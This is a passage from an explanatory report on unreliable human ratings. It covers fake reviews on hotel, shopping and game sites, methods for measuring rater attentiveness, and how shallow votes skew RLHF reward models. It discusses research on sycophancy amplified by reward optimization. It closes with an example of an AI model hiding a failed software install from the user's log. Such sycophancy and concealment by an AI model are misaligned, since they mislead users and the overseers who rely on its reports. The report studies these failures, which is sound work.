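| Share of one- and two-star reviews | 15% | 25% |
| Share of five-star reviews | 44% | 31% |
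| Reviews per hotel | 42 | 120 |

TripAdvisor's lower ratings may come from people who never stayed at the hotel, but the site may also attract travelers who are harder to please. To distinguish between these explanations, Mayzlin and colleagues looked at where the gap between the two sites was widest. If TripAdvisor's users are harsher in general, they should be harsher about every hotel, no matter who owns the one next door, whereas bad reviews planted by competitors should widen the gap for hotels with a nearby rival that has a strong reason to cheat.

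The researchers argued that small owners have the strongest incentive to fake reviews. A fake review helps one hotel, but if someone discovers it, the punishment can fall on every hotel the owner has, a risk that an owner with a single hotel doesn't run. In Ireland, TripAdvisor put a warning on one hotel after an executive there solicited positive reviews, and also removed reviews from other hotels in the same group.

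The gaps fit this reasoning. For a hotel with 120 TripAdvisor reviews, about 30 of them one or two stars, the estimates imply about six more negative reviews if an independent hotel with a small owner stands within half a kilometer than if the hotel has no neighbor. An independent hotel with a small owner also had about seven more five-star reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. So the open site seems to have attracted both false praise and false criticism.

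The evidence is stronger for fake negative reviews than for fake positive ones. TripAdvisor's users might like small independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, which would produce extra five-star reviews without any cheating. When the researchers accounted for features such as a hotel's age and class, the estimated effects of ownership and independence on five-star reviews fell by about half, and unmeasured features might explain some of the rest. Differing tastes are a less plausible explanation for the negative reviews, because travelers on one site have little obvious reason to dislike a hotel based on who owns the one next door. A check with a third site, Orbitz, gave similar results, though some of the effects were smaller.

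The study compares hotels that have more reason to cheat with hotels that have less. It doesn't identify individual fake reviews, and it can't be used to estimate how many TripAdvisor had in total. Most of the 0.43-star difference between the sites therefore remains unexplained.

### Tickets and hours played

Rotten Tomatoes, a film review site, began checking for ticket purchases after people gave bad scores to films that hadn't come out yet. The most recent case at the time was *Captain Marvel*, according to AP's *Rotten Tomatoes to link audience ratings to ticket purchases*. Since May 2019, the site has marked a rating as verified when it can confirm that the person bought a ticket on Fandango, the ticket seller that owns Rotten Tomatoes. Rotten Tomatoes (2024) still gave this definition, which excludes anyone who pays cash at the cinema.

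Where Rotten Tomatoes can verify ticket purchases, it shows the verified score by default, and visitors can click to see a score that includes everyone, according to its information page. This is sensible because visitors can see whether verified buyers and other raters disagree.

Steam, Valve's computer game store, can go further because it also records how long people play. According to Steam's *User Reviews*, only users with recorded playing time can review a game. Steam's *Read, Rate, and Discuss* says this includes people who played a free game or activated a code obtained elsewhere. But Steam calculates a game's overall score only from customers who bought it through the store. PC Gamer's *Steam review scores will no longer include unpaid games of any kind* explains that developers could hand out free codes to inflate their scores.

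Steam shows the reviewer's playing time with each review, so readers can give less weight to one written after ten minutes of play. Steam tells developers that it also records the playing time when the review was written. If someone keeps playing for a long time after posting a negative review, Steam may ask them to update it. A store that does this knows how much each reviewer had used the product and can get a second opinion from the same person after more use.

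Ignoring reviews by people who hardly played a game can bias its score, because playing time depends partly on whether the person likes the game. People leave negative reviews sooner than positive ones, according to PC Gamer's *Steam study finds users leave negative reviews more quickly than positive ones*, and one likely reason is that people stop playing games they dislike. Suppose 60 of 100 reviewers like a game and 40 don't, and that 50 of the fans but only 10 of the critics play for more than ten hours. Counting everyone, the game's score is 60% positive. If the store counts only people who played for more than ten hours, the score rises to 83%.

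### What a receipt doesn't prove

A seller can get around a proof-of-purchase rule by asking someone to buy the product in the normal way and post a five-star review. The seller then privately refunds the money, so the shop's records show a real customer and sale.

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied Amazon products whose sellers bought reviews, mostly through private Facebook groups. Some of these products already had many reviews and high ratings. *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (He, 2023) reports that ratings and review numbers rose briefly after sellers started recruiting. When the sellers stopped, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. The researchers infer that most of the sellers were hiding poor products, because if the products were good and the sellers only wanted them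 noticed, satisfied customers should have kept the ratings high afterwards.

The products' sales ranks improved by 12.5% on average, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *How Fake Customer Reviews Do and Don't Work*, but the gains in ratings and sales tended to fade within one or two months. Amazon deletes large numbers of reviews, but Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) find in *Misinformation and Mistrust* that platforms' incentives to police manipulation have important limits. Shoppers can't easily protect themselves either. According to UCLA Anderson Review, when the same researchers showed people products, the participants often trusted those with fake reviews and were suspicious of those with honest reviews.

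Ratings from people with genuine receipts still have selection bias, because buyers chose the product expecting to like it. A purchase also doesn't prove use. People buy books they never open and walk out of films halfway through. For games, playing time is better evidence, but it also includes hours when the game was left running overnight.

### From shoppers to AI raters

At the clothing company, people who hadn't bought an item rated it lower than buyers did. People who rate an AI answer without checking it may well rate it too high, as in the earlier example of the confident but wrong answer. Some will rate it too low, for instance when they see six paragraphs, give up and click thumbs-down on a correct answer. In each case people are rating something they did see, such as a shop's range or the length of a reply, so unchecked ratings of an answer measure something other than its accuracy.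 To find out whether those ratings are too high or too low, a developer needs ratings of the same answers from people who did check.

An equal shift in every output's score would do a reward model little harm, because the differences between scores would not change. If the people who never run the shop owner's two scripts rate both of them half a star too high, the scripts keep their order. The ratings put the working script at a disadvantage only if those people favor the tidier one. A developer should therefore worry more about which outputs these people overrate than about whether their ratings are too high overall.

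Proof of purchase has no useful equivalent in a chatbot. Nearly everyone who rates an answer has received it, so requiring proof of receipt would exclude almost nobody. But the user may not have used the answer, just as someone with a game in their Steam account may never have started it. The clothing company could match reviews to purchases because it recorded every sale. An AI company can sometimes check use in a similar way, if the user runs a script inside the company's product. If the user copies the script to another computer, the company usually can't see what happens to it.

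Some chatbot users may behave like the unofficial brand managers. Someone annoyed that a new model has replaced an old one, or that the company has changed its usage limits, can click thumbs-down and perhaps has no better way to complain. Training a reward model on that click would count it as a judgment of the answer. It's unclear how often this happens, but a comment box might reveal some cases, as phrases like "go back to" did at the clothing company.

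Deliberate fraud probably matters less in private chats, where few users gain anything from a false thumbs-up, than on a public leaderboard such as Arena's, where a company benefits when its model ranks higher.

Steam's experience with short playing times is relevant to both kinds of site. A programmer who spots a nonexistent function in the third line of a script may click thumbs-down after five seconds without running it. A developer who discards every rating made that quickly would lose some of the best-informed complaints along with the careless ones.

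## How to measure how closely a rater engaged

If a developer stores only the click and the time, a quick but well-informed complaint looks the same in the data as a careless click. To tell them apart, researchers have asked raters the same question twice, timed their choices, tracked their eye and mouse movements across the page, and counted how often they prefer the better of two models.

### Asking the same question twice

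Someone who has read an answer and formed an opinion of it should rate it about the same way next week. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave answers that were close to random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The person has no opinion but answers anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

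Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for AI replies. They found 44 cases in which one person scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and sorted them into four types.

| Type | Cases | Example of a reply | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in response to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
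| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral response to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | The user's own question, repeated word for word | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement | 63 and 85 |

A constructed preference is an opinion the rater forms on the spot from whatever seems important. The same rater can find the reply about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive another. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a rater misunderstanding the task or not reading the reply.

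The 57% covers only cases the researchers picked for their differing scores, so it doesn't mean that most ratings are non-attitudes. At an earlier step in their search, the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 (20%) of 683 pairs of near-identical items, which is a better guide to how common the problem is. The researchers also used their own judgment to divide the cases into types. They couldn't see what the raters were thinking, so they asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. On that basis, they classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes.

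Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain why these raters are inconsistent. They say the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently, and that it varies with the wording and the type of content, which random slips would not do.

Their evidence about wording comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. Two prompts asked, in different technical terms, how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One rater gave 100 to one version and 0 to the other. Across all raters, the version that mentioned "ignoring alarms" scored 15 points higher on average. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

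Random clicking wouldn't shift the average in one direction, but skimming and reacting to an alarming word might, so the shift is better evidence against random clicking than against shallow reading. The researchers think that the rater who gave 47 to a reply that only repeated the question probably hadn't read it. Inattention is therefore part of the explanation, but nobody knows how large a part. Developers need to know whether raters skimmed or had no real opinion, because they can tell raters to slow down, but reading "Hi there!" more carefully won't give someone a real opinion about it.

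Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent raters change the final labels. For each rater in PluriHarms, they measured how much the scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, and divided this by the variation in random sets of that rater's scores. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. The researchers report that filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority label (harmful or not harmful) for 18.6% of prompts.

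That figure comes from simulated panels of five raters. In the paper's appendix, 17 prompts changed label when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. So part of the effect may come from using a different group of raters, regardless of how consistent they are. The measure can also penalize careful raters. For example, a privacy theme could include both a question about where a bank's chief executive went to college and a request for schoolchildren's personal details, which a careful rater should score very differently. The researchers leave open whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model.

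*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that repeated side-by-side choices, which are closer to what reward models usually learn from. People compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%). Some of the other 24 may have been switches to "about the same" rather than reversals. People who had first called an answer "much better" repeated their choice 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better", but with so few pairs the difference could easily be chance.

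These raters wrote the questions themselves, so they had more reason than most to hold an opinion. They still agreed with themselves slightly less often than InstructGPT's contractors, who had a different task, agreed with one another (about 73%).

Different kinds of raters can produce the same repeat rate. Ignoring ties, a developer would see a rate of 68% if people had a firm opinion on 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, because half of the remaining 64% would match by luck. The developer would also see 68% if people leaned toward one answer in every pair and chose it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In the first case, most of the labels carry no information and the developer should try to find and remove them, while in the second, every label carries some. To distinguish the two cases, the developer would have to ask about the same pairs several more times.

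Having raters repeat items costs little when they are employees. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people can't simply remember their first answers. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 job. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, so the method won't work for most users who only occasionally click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

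### Timing the choice

A developer can record how long nearly every rater takes to choose, including users who never agreed to a second session. One psychological theory of what these times mean is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person choosing between two options gathers evidence little by little. The running total drifts toward the option they like more, but random noise pushes it back and forth, and the person chooses when the total reaches one of two boundaries. The closer the options are in value, the longer this takes.

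Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, connect this theory to reward models. In their version, the speed of the drift is the score gap v = r(A) − r(B), and the boundaries are at +1/2 and −1/2. The chance of choosing A then follows the same Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use, and the average time is

average time = tanh(v/2) / (2v)

Here tanh is a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The average time is longest when the gap is zero, at 1/4 in the model's units. The table gives other times as a share of that maximum.

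| Score gap | Chance of choosing A | Average time, compared with a toss-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 33% |

When the gap grows from 3 to 6, nearly everyone still picks A, but the average response time falls by almost half. A developer could therefore use response times to estimate how strongly people prefer an answer, which is hard to learn from choices that nearly all go the same way.

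Sun and colleagues tested this on records of 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. Given 16 earlier choices, their program predicted the choices of people unlike those in its training data with 70.5% accuracy when it also had the response times and 63.1% when it didn't.

A person can take in two snacks at a glance, so nearly all of the measured time goes into deciding. Someone comparing two long AI answers should spend most of the time reading, so skipping the reading shortens the time regardless of how strongly they prefer the winner. Under the drift-diffusion model, a two-second choice between two essays would imply a very strong preference, but the rater more likely didn't read them.

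Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested response times on real judgments of AI text in *ResponseRank*. Because some people are faster than others, their method compares times only within the same annotator's work. It also groups texts by length. It then trains the reward model to give a larger score gap to choices the annotator made faster. On artificial data with simulated response times, the method matched standard training with 61 to 83% as many comparisons.

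On MultiPref, a dataset of judgments from 227 crowdworkers, response times were of little use. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this may be because the workers also had to say how strong each preference was and justify it, which added time unrelated to the choice. If so, response times might be more useful in a simpler task. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair did help. Training the reward model to give larger reward gaps to pairs with more agreement raised its score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 3 percentage points.

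### Watching people read

Reading time would be easier to interpret if the developer knew what the rater was looking at. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of AI responses so that people had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Three of the 300 participants judged each pair.

Raters often decided before they finished reading. They rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more and more toward the end, especially in the response they went on to reject. Reading less didn't go with more disagreement, since raters who agreed with each other had covered 58% of the words and raters who disagreed had covered 57%. Even a careful reader stays well below 100%, because people barely pause on words like "the". As de Langis and colleagues note, a rater who covers few words may be careless or may have seen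 right away that one response was much worse.

Raters who disagreed also read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. That fits the idea that hard choices take longer. So if a developer discards fast ratings, disputed ones will make up a larger share of those that remain.

Rereading was more common among raters who agreed, while switching between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed. All of these results use agreement as the standard, but people who skim can also agree. The blurring may also have made people read more closely than usual. In a pilot, some participants said it helped them focus, and others complained that it slowed them down.

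In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) left the text readable and tracked people's mouse movements and, through their webcams, their eyes. The participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, chose topics they wanted to learn about and asked AI models their own questions. They had to ask at least three questions and spend at least 90 seconds on each topic. Despite these requirements, some barely read the responses.

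The researchers trained programs to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Programs that saw only the text were right about 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. A program that used reading behavior, such as how long the person looked at each response and how far they got, was right 64% of the time. Mouse movements helped more than eye movements, mainly because people have to scroll through long responses. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory study of 24 people with dedicated eye-tracking equipment, also found that people read the responses they preferred differently from the ones they didn't.

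A measure can predict which response a rater will choose without showing whether they chose carefully. Chang and colleagues found that the further people read into a response, the more likely they were to prefer it. They explain this by saying that people finish what they like, but people may also prefer a response because they happened to finish it. Someone who reads only the left-hand response and then picks it is very easy to predict but has made a poor comparison. To spot such raters, a developer should look at how much of the rejected response they read. If a programmer rejects a script after reading three lines, the judgment may be sound, but the developer will know how little of the script it was based on.

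A company can record scrolling without a camera, though Chang and colleagues warn that research like theirs may encourage companies to track people without their consent. Even a complete record of what happens on the page can make a thorough rater look careless, because a rater who tests a script elsewhere may look at the answer for only a few seconds.

### Comparing a strong model with a weak one

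Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a test that needs no repeats, timers or cameras. When a chatbot shows a user two answers and asks which is better, the company can have a stronger model write one and a weaker model write the other. An attentive user should pick the stronger model's answer more often than not, while someone who clicks at random will pick it half the time. In their model, for each user,

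P(stronger model chosen) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model's answer. It is usually below 100% because the weaker model sometimes writes the better answer. The user's attentiveness, η, ranges from 0 for someone who chooses at random to 1 for someone who judges as well as a fully attentive user.

Suppose μ is 0.7. A user who picks the stronger model 11 times out of 20, or 55% of the time, has an estimated attentiveness of 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25. A user who picks it 14 times has an estimated attentiveness of 1. Only three choices separate a mostly careless user from a fully attentive one, and that difference could easily be luck. The estimate's standard error, the typical size of its random error, is about 0.56. A user who tosses a coin every time has about a 6% chance of picking the stronger model at least 14 times, and a fully attentive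 user has about an 11% chance of picking it at most 11 times.

Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 625 choices from the same user, and few users will ever supply that many. Chang and colleagues cite research in which only 1 to 3% of users gave any feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Cai and Li partly solve this problem by analyzing all users together with a procedure called expectation-maximization. It starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across the group. From that guess and a user's choices, it calculates how likely each level of attentiveness is for that user. It then uses these results to revise the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. If most users turn out to be attentive, the procedure rates someone with 11 out of 20 as more likely to be attentive than it would in a less attentive group. The company can then keep only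 users who are, for example, at least 95% likely to be above a chosen level. Pooling users gives a good estimate for the group, but it adds little information about a person who has made only a few choices.

The company also has to know μ, which can't be worked out from users' choices alone. If users pick the stronger model 60% of the time, they could be fully attentive with a μ of 0.6, or mostly careless (η = 0.2) with a μ of 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having engineers or language experts judge a few tens of pairs. An error in μ raises or lowers every user's estimated attentiveness together, so it does little harm if the company only wants to rank its users.

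A more serious difficulty is that μ may differ between users. Someone who mostly asks easy questions, which the weaker model answers nearly as well, might have a μ of 0.55. Even if they read every word, they would pick the stronger model only about 55% of the time and look careless. Cai and Li assume in their main analysis that μ is the same for everyone, and suggest sorting users into similar groups when it isn't.

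Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. The simulated users sometimes chose according to an existing reward model, which stood in for an attentive person, and otherwise chose at random. Cai and Li then trained a small language model, either on all the choices or only on those left after removing the 20% of users who seemed least attentive. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of the untrained version.

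| How often the stronger model's answer is better (μ) | All users | Least attentive 20% removed | Removal based on true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% (same model twice) | 59% | 59% | 67% |

As expected, the method does nothing when the same model writes both answers. A wide gap makes careless users easier to identify, but Cai and Li warn that very weak losing answers can also make the choices less useful for training. How many users to remove depends on how many are careless, because removing too many leaves a company short of data.

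These results show that the method can find users who choose at random, if users' behavior follows the formula. Every careless user in the simulation chose at random, so the results can't show whether the method would find real careless users.

### Raters who always pick the tidier answer

Careless raters often follow a habit rather than choosing at random. In the earlier example of the shop owner's two scripts, script A is tidy but crashes, and script B is plain but works. Suppose a rater always picks whichever answer looks tidier. They will pick A again next week, so a repeat test will show perfect consistency. If the difference in tidiness is obvious, they will choose quickly, and a method based on response times will record a strong preference. They may also read both scripts from start to finish without running either, and a reading tracker will then record them as conscientious.

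The strong-against-weak test can also mistake a rater who goes by tidiness for an attentive one, because better models often write tidier answers too. Suppose that, in 20 pairs, the stronger model's answer is better in 14 and looks tidier in 17. A careful rater who gets every pair right picks the stronger model 14 times and, with μ at 0.7, has an estimated attentiveness of 1. The tidiness rater picks it 17 times and gets an estimate of 1.75, which is above the highest value the method allows. A company that ranks users this way would trust the tidiness rater more than the careful one.

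Ghafouri and colleagues describe a more innocent version of the same problem. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, so a repeat test won't show that they are judging different things. The researchers recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the instructions and comparing how different groups respond to the same items. An interview might also reveal the tidiness habit, if the rater is aware of it.

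To detect a rater who judges by appearance, a developer needs pairs in which the better answer is the plainer one. Over many such pairs, this rater would pick the better answer less than half the time, unlike a careful rater or one who guesses at random. But someone has to establish beforehand which answer is better, as with planted test questions. A record of whether the rater ran the code is more direct evidence of checking, although a rater can run it and ignore the error message.

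## How shallow ratings change the reward that is learned

A developer may know roughly how many raters checked an answer without knowing which ones did. The effect of the raters who didn't check depends on how they choose. With the shop owner's two scripts, raters who clicked at random only narrowed the working script's lead, while raters who shared a preference for tidiness put the broken script ahead.

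### Two kinds of vote in one dataset

A small model shows when this happens. It is an illustration, not a published result, though several published models resemble it. A rater compares answers A and B. With probability e, the rater checks both and judges their true quality. Otherwise the rater goes by a surface cue, such as polish. Write Δq for A's lead in quality, Δs for A's lead in polish, and β for how strongly polish sways a rater who hasn't checked. Either lead can be negative. Then

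P(A preferred to B) = e × σ(Δq) + (1 − e) × σ(β × Δs)

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a gap into a probability. Training then finds the single score gap that would produce the same percentage of votes for A. When both leads are small, σ is almost a straight line, and the result is about

learned gap ≈ e × Δq + (1 − e) × β × Δs

The reward model therefore learns a blend of quality and polish, giving quality less weight as fewer people check the output. The formula simplifies real rating by leaving out anything between checking and glancing, and by assuming that people who check are right on average.

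### Random clicking

If β is zero, raters who haven't checked choose at random. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes annotators this way, and Cai and Li made the same assumption in their test for attentive users.

Suppose A leads by 1 in quality, so that 73% of careful raters choose it. If only 40% of votes are careful (e = 0.4) and the rest are random, A gets 59% of all votes. It still wins, but the learned reward gap falls from 1 to 0.37.

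A smaller lead takes more votes to detect. With n votes, A's share has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. The developer needs about 19 votes for A's lead over 50% to be twice the standard error if everyone is careful, and about 117 if only 40% are. When a fraction e of raters are careful and the rest click at random, A's lead shrinks to e times its size, and the developer needs about 1/e² times as many votes, or roughly six times as many at e = 0.4.

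*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) finds the same rate in a different setting. If a share ρ of comparisons have the wrong label, the number of comparisons needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ρ)². Random clicks match the careful judgment half the time, so ρ is (1 − e)/2 and the two formulas agree. According to *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), random flips reduce a label's average adjustment in training but not the variation around it.

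Random clicking also shrinks wide gaps more than narrow ones.

| A's true lead in quality | Careful raters choosing A | All votes for A at e = 0.4 | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 59% | 0.37 |
| 3 | 95% | 68% | 0.76 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 70% | 0.84 |

Someone who clicks at random is as likely to choose a disastrous answer as an excellent one, so answer A can't get more than 70% of the votes, however good it is. As a result, the reward model barely distinguishes a bad answer from a disastrous one.

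Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, also describe a milder kind of inattention, which multiplies the quality gap between two responses by a number below 1. These raters make most of their mistakes on close pairs and still usually reject a much worse response. Training seems to cope fairly well with such errors. For *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of them differed from those a noise-free rater would have given. The scaling trend they had found with clean labels persisted, though the fit was slightly looser. They suspect that noisy labels take more samples to average out.

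### When attention depends on the answer

Random clicking would leave the order of the answers intact if raters paid equal attention to every pair, but long answers probably get less careful votes. In the study by de Langis and colleagues, people skipped more words toward the end of a response. Kaufmann and colleagues found that raters agreed slightly less about longer texts, but this is weak evidence because the median correlation was only −0.07 and long answers may also be harder to tell apart.

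Suppose 80% of votes on short answers are careful, but only 20% of votes on long reports are. A small slip in a short answer lowers its quality by 0.5, and a serious error in a report lowers it by 1.5. The reward model learns a penalty of about 0.40 for the slip and 0.26 for the serious error.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states that when noise differs between prompts, choices reveal only the quality gap divided by the noise. A nearly even vote on two reports could mean that they are equally good or that few people read them, and more votes of the same kind won't show which is true. Liu and colleagues' statistical survey of RLHF covers corrections that allow for a person being reliable on some types of prompt and unreliable on others. Such a correction could restore the penalty for the serious error if the developer had separate evidence of how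 carefully people read reports.

Uneven attention can even reverse how a reward model ranks answers to the same question. For example, a question might have a good short answer (quality 1), a bad short answer (quality −1) and a long answer that is better than both (quality 1.5). When both answers in a pair are short, 90% of votes might be careful, compared with only 10% when one is long.

| Pair | Votes for the better answer |
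|---|---|
| Good short answer against bad short answer | 84% |
| Long answer against good short answer | 51% |
| Long answer against bad short answer | 54% |

The long answer wins both of its comparisons, with an average of 53% of the votes. The good short answer loses one but averages 67%. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when raters differ in ways the training can't take into account, the learned scores rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that this rule favors the answer that does best on average against a randomly drawn rival. If the dataset contains each pair equally often, the reward model therefore scores the good short answer above the long one. This happens because these raters don't read the long answer, even though none of them prefers short answers.

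### Random votes on a leaderboard

When votes are limited, random clicking can change a ranking even if attention is uniform. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took 55,000 Arena votes covering 64 models, replaced some with random ones, and recalculated the leaderboard positions of three models.

| Model | Original position | With 1% random votes | With 5% | With 10% |
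|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places, one up and one down. Chance would produce movement in both directions among closely matched models, and the three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons. The result dates from 2024 and uses only a small part of Arena's data, which had reached about two million votes by that October. With more votes per model, the same share of random clicks should move the rankings less.

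Zhao and colleagues treated the original votes as genuine, but they had no way to estimate how many visitors click at random. Disagreement is a poor guide to which votes are random, because a vote against the majority may come from a careful person with different tastes. The researchers asked four computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions, and the students agreed very little despite having unlimited time and clear instructions. The researchers suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of models with other people's, because careful raters tend to agree more about models than about single answers.

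In a second simulation, Zhao and colleagues gave 10% of the votes to a model that someone wanted to promote. They tried this with three models, and each rose by at least four places. Unlike random votes, these votes all push in the same direction. Raters who share a preference for polish can also push ratings in one direction without intending to.

### A shared preference for polish

Suppose a plain, correct answer scores 1 higher in quality and 1 lower in polish than a polished, wrong one, and β is 1.5.

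| Share of votes that are careful (e) | Votes for the correct answer | Learned gap in its favor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 57% | 0.27 |
| 58% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 40% | 40% | −0.40 |
| 0% | 18% | −1.50 |

The correct answer ranks first only when more than about 58% of votes are careful, so the wrong answer can win even when most raters checked. This happens because skimmers agree with one another more than checkers do. In this example, 82% of skimmers choose the polished, wrong answer, while 73% of checkers choose the correct one. If polish swayed skimmers less, the threshold would be lower.

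More labels make the mistake more certain. At e = 0.4, the correct answer has about a 25% chance of winning a majority of 11 votes, a 2% chance with 101 votes, and practically no chance with 1,001.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, reach the same conclusion about a different source of error, sustained stress, which they suggest may lead annotators to prefer emotionally validating answers. If stressed raters supply a share f of the labels, and stress changes their chance of choosing an answer by δ, the overall vote shifts by f × δ, even if the raters work independently and however many labels the developer collects. In the polish example, f is 60% and δ is −55 percentage points, so the vote falls from 73% to 40%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the effect of stress as a hypothesis, and their numbers are illustrative.

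Raters who judge by polish often pick the better answer. If the correct answer also led by 1 in polish, it would get 78% of the votes at e = 0.4, more than from careful raters alone. If the more polished answer is the better one in nine pairs out of ten, a reward model trained on these raters' votes would rank about 90% of pairs correctly, and a developer who tested it on a random sample might be satisfied.

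### How optimization finds the mistakes

The other 10% of pairs matter more once the developer uses the scores to choose answers. One way is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the user receives the highest-scoring one. For example, a model might give the plain correct answer to a question 80% of the time and the polished wrong one 20% of the time.

| Answers written (N) | User gets the wrong answer, e = 0.7 | User gets the wrong answer, e = 0.4 |
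|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 59% |
| 16 | Almost never | 97% |

At e = 0.4, the polished answer is chosen whenever the model writes it at least once. The share of raters who voted for the correct answer differed by only 17 percentage points between the two cases, but with 16 answers to choose from, the user gets almost opposite results.

Reinforcement learning usually changes the model more gradually, because developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(score gap / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. The learned gap of 0.40 favors the wrong answer, so that answer's share rises from 20% to 27% if λ is 1 and to 93% if λ is 0.1. A strong penalty limits the damage but also limits what the model can learn from the sound ratings.

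Optimizing for a reward learned from shallow ratings doesn't necessarily lower quality. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that a small amount of optimization makes a trait more common if the trait correlates with high scores among the starting model's answers. At e = 0.4, the learned score is roughly 0.4 times quality plus 0.9 times polish. If quality and polish vary by similar amounts and are unrelated, choosing high-scoring answers improves both, though polish improves faster. Average quality falls only if the correlation between them is below −0.44. That could happen on hard questions, where good answers admit doubt and bad ones sound confident. If more than 60% of votes are careful, this approximation never predicts a fall in average quality.

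Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N selection produced more agreement as N grew, while on the others it produced less. This is good evidence that selection amplifies whatever a reward model scores highly, but weaker evidence about shallow rating, because people may prefer to hear that they are right even after reading carefully.

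Shapira and colleagues also show that only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can teach a reward model to favor agreement. The same reasoning applies to polish, so a developer who can collect only a few careful ratings should use them on pairs where the better answer looks worse. In the example above, raising the share of careful votes above 58% on those pairs would be enough, even if raters kept skimming the rest. It is difficult, though, to find those pairs without first checking every pair.

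Another remedy is to subtract points for the cue itself. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. Applying the penalty requires a program that reliably detects agreement, and they warn that a model trained against such a program may exploit its mistakes.

They also suspect, but haven't tested, that ratings from people who wrote the prompt themselves encourage more sycophancy than ratings from outside annotators. A user who holds a mistaken belief will probably prefer an answer that agrees with it. If so, this is a drawback of using ordinary users as raters, even though they know better than outside annotators what they wanted.

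### When the rater can't see what went wrong

In the cases so far, a rater could have found the better answer by checking, but sometimes the evidence needed to check isn't available. In the software-installation example from Lang and colleagues, the user sees only a log, and the assistant can hide errors from that log.

The assistant first installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics card. It earns 10 more points if it succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. It loses a further r points if it hides the failure, because the user would object. If only the drivers appear in the log, the assistant may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. The user suspects a hidden failure with probability p.

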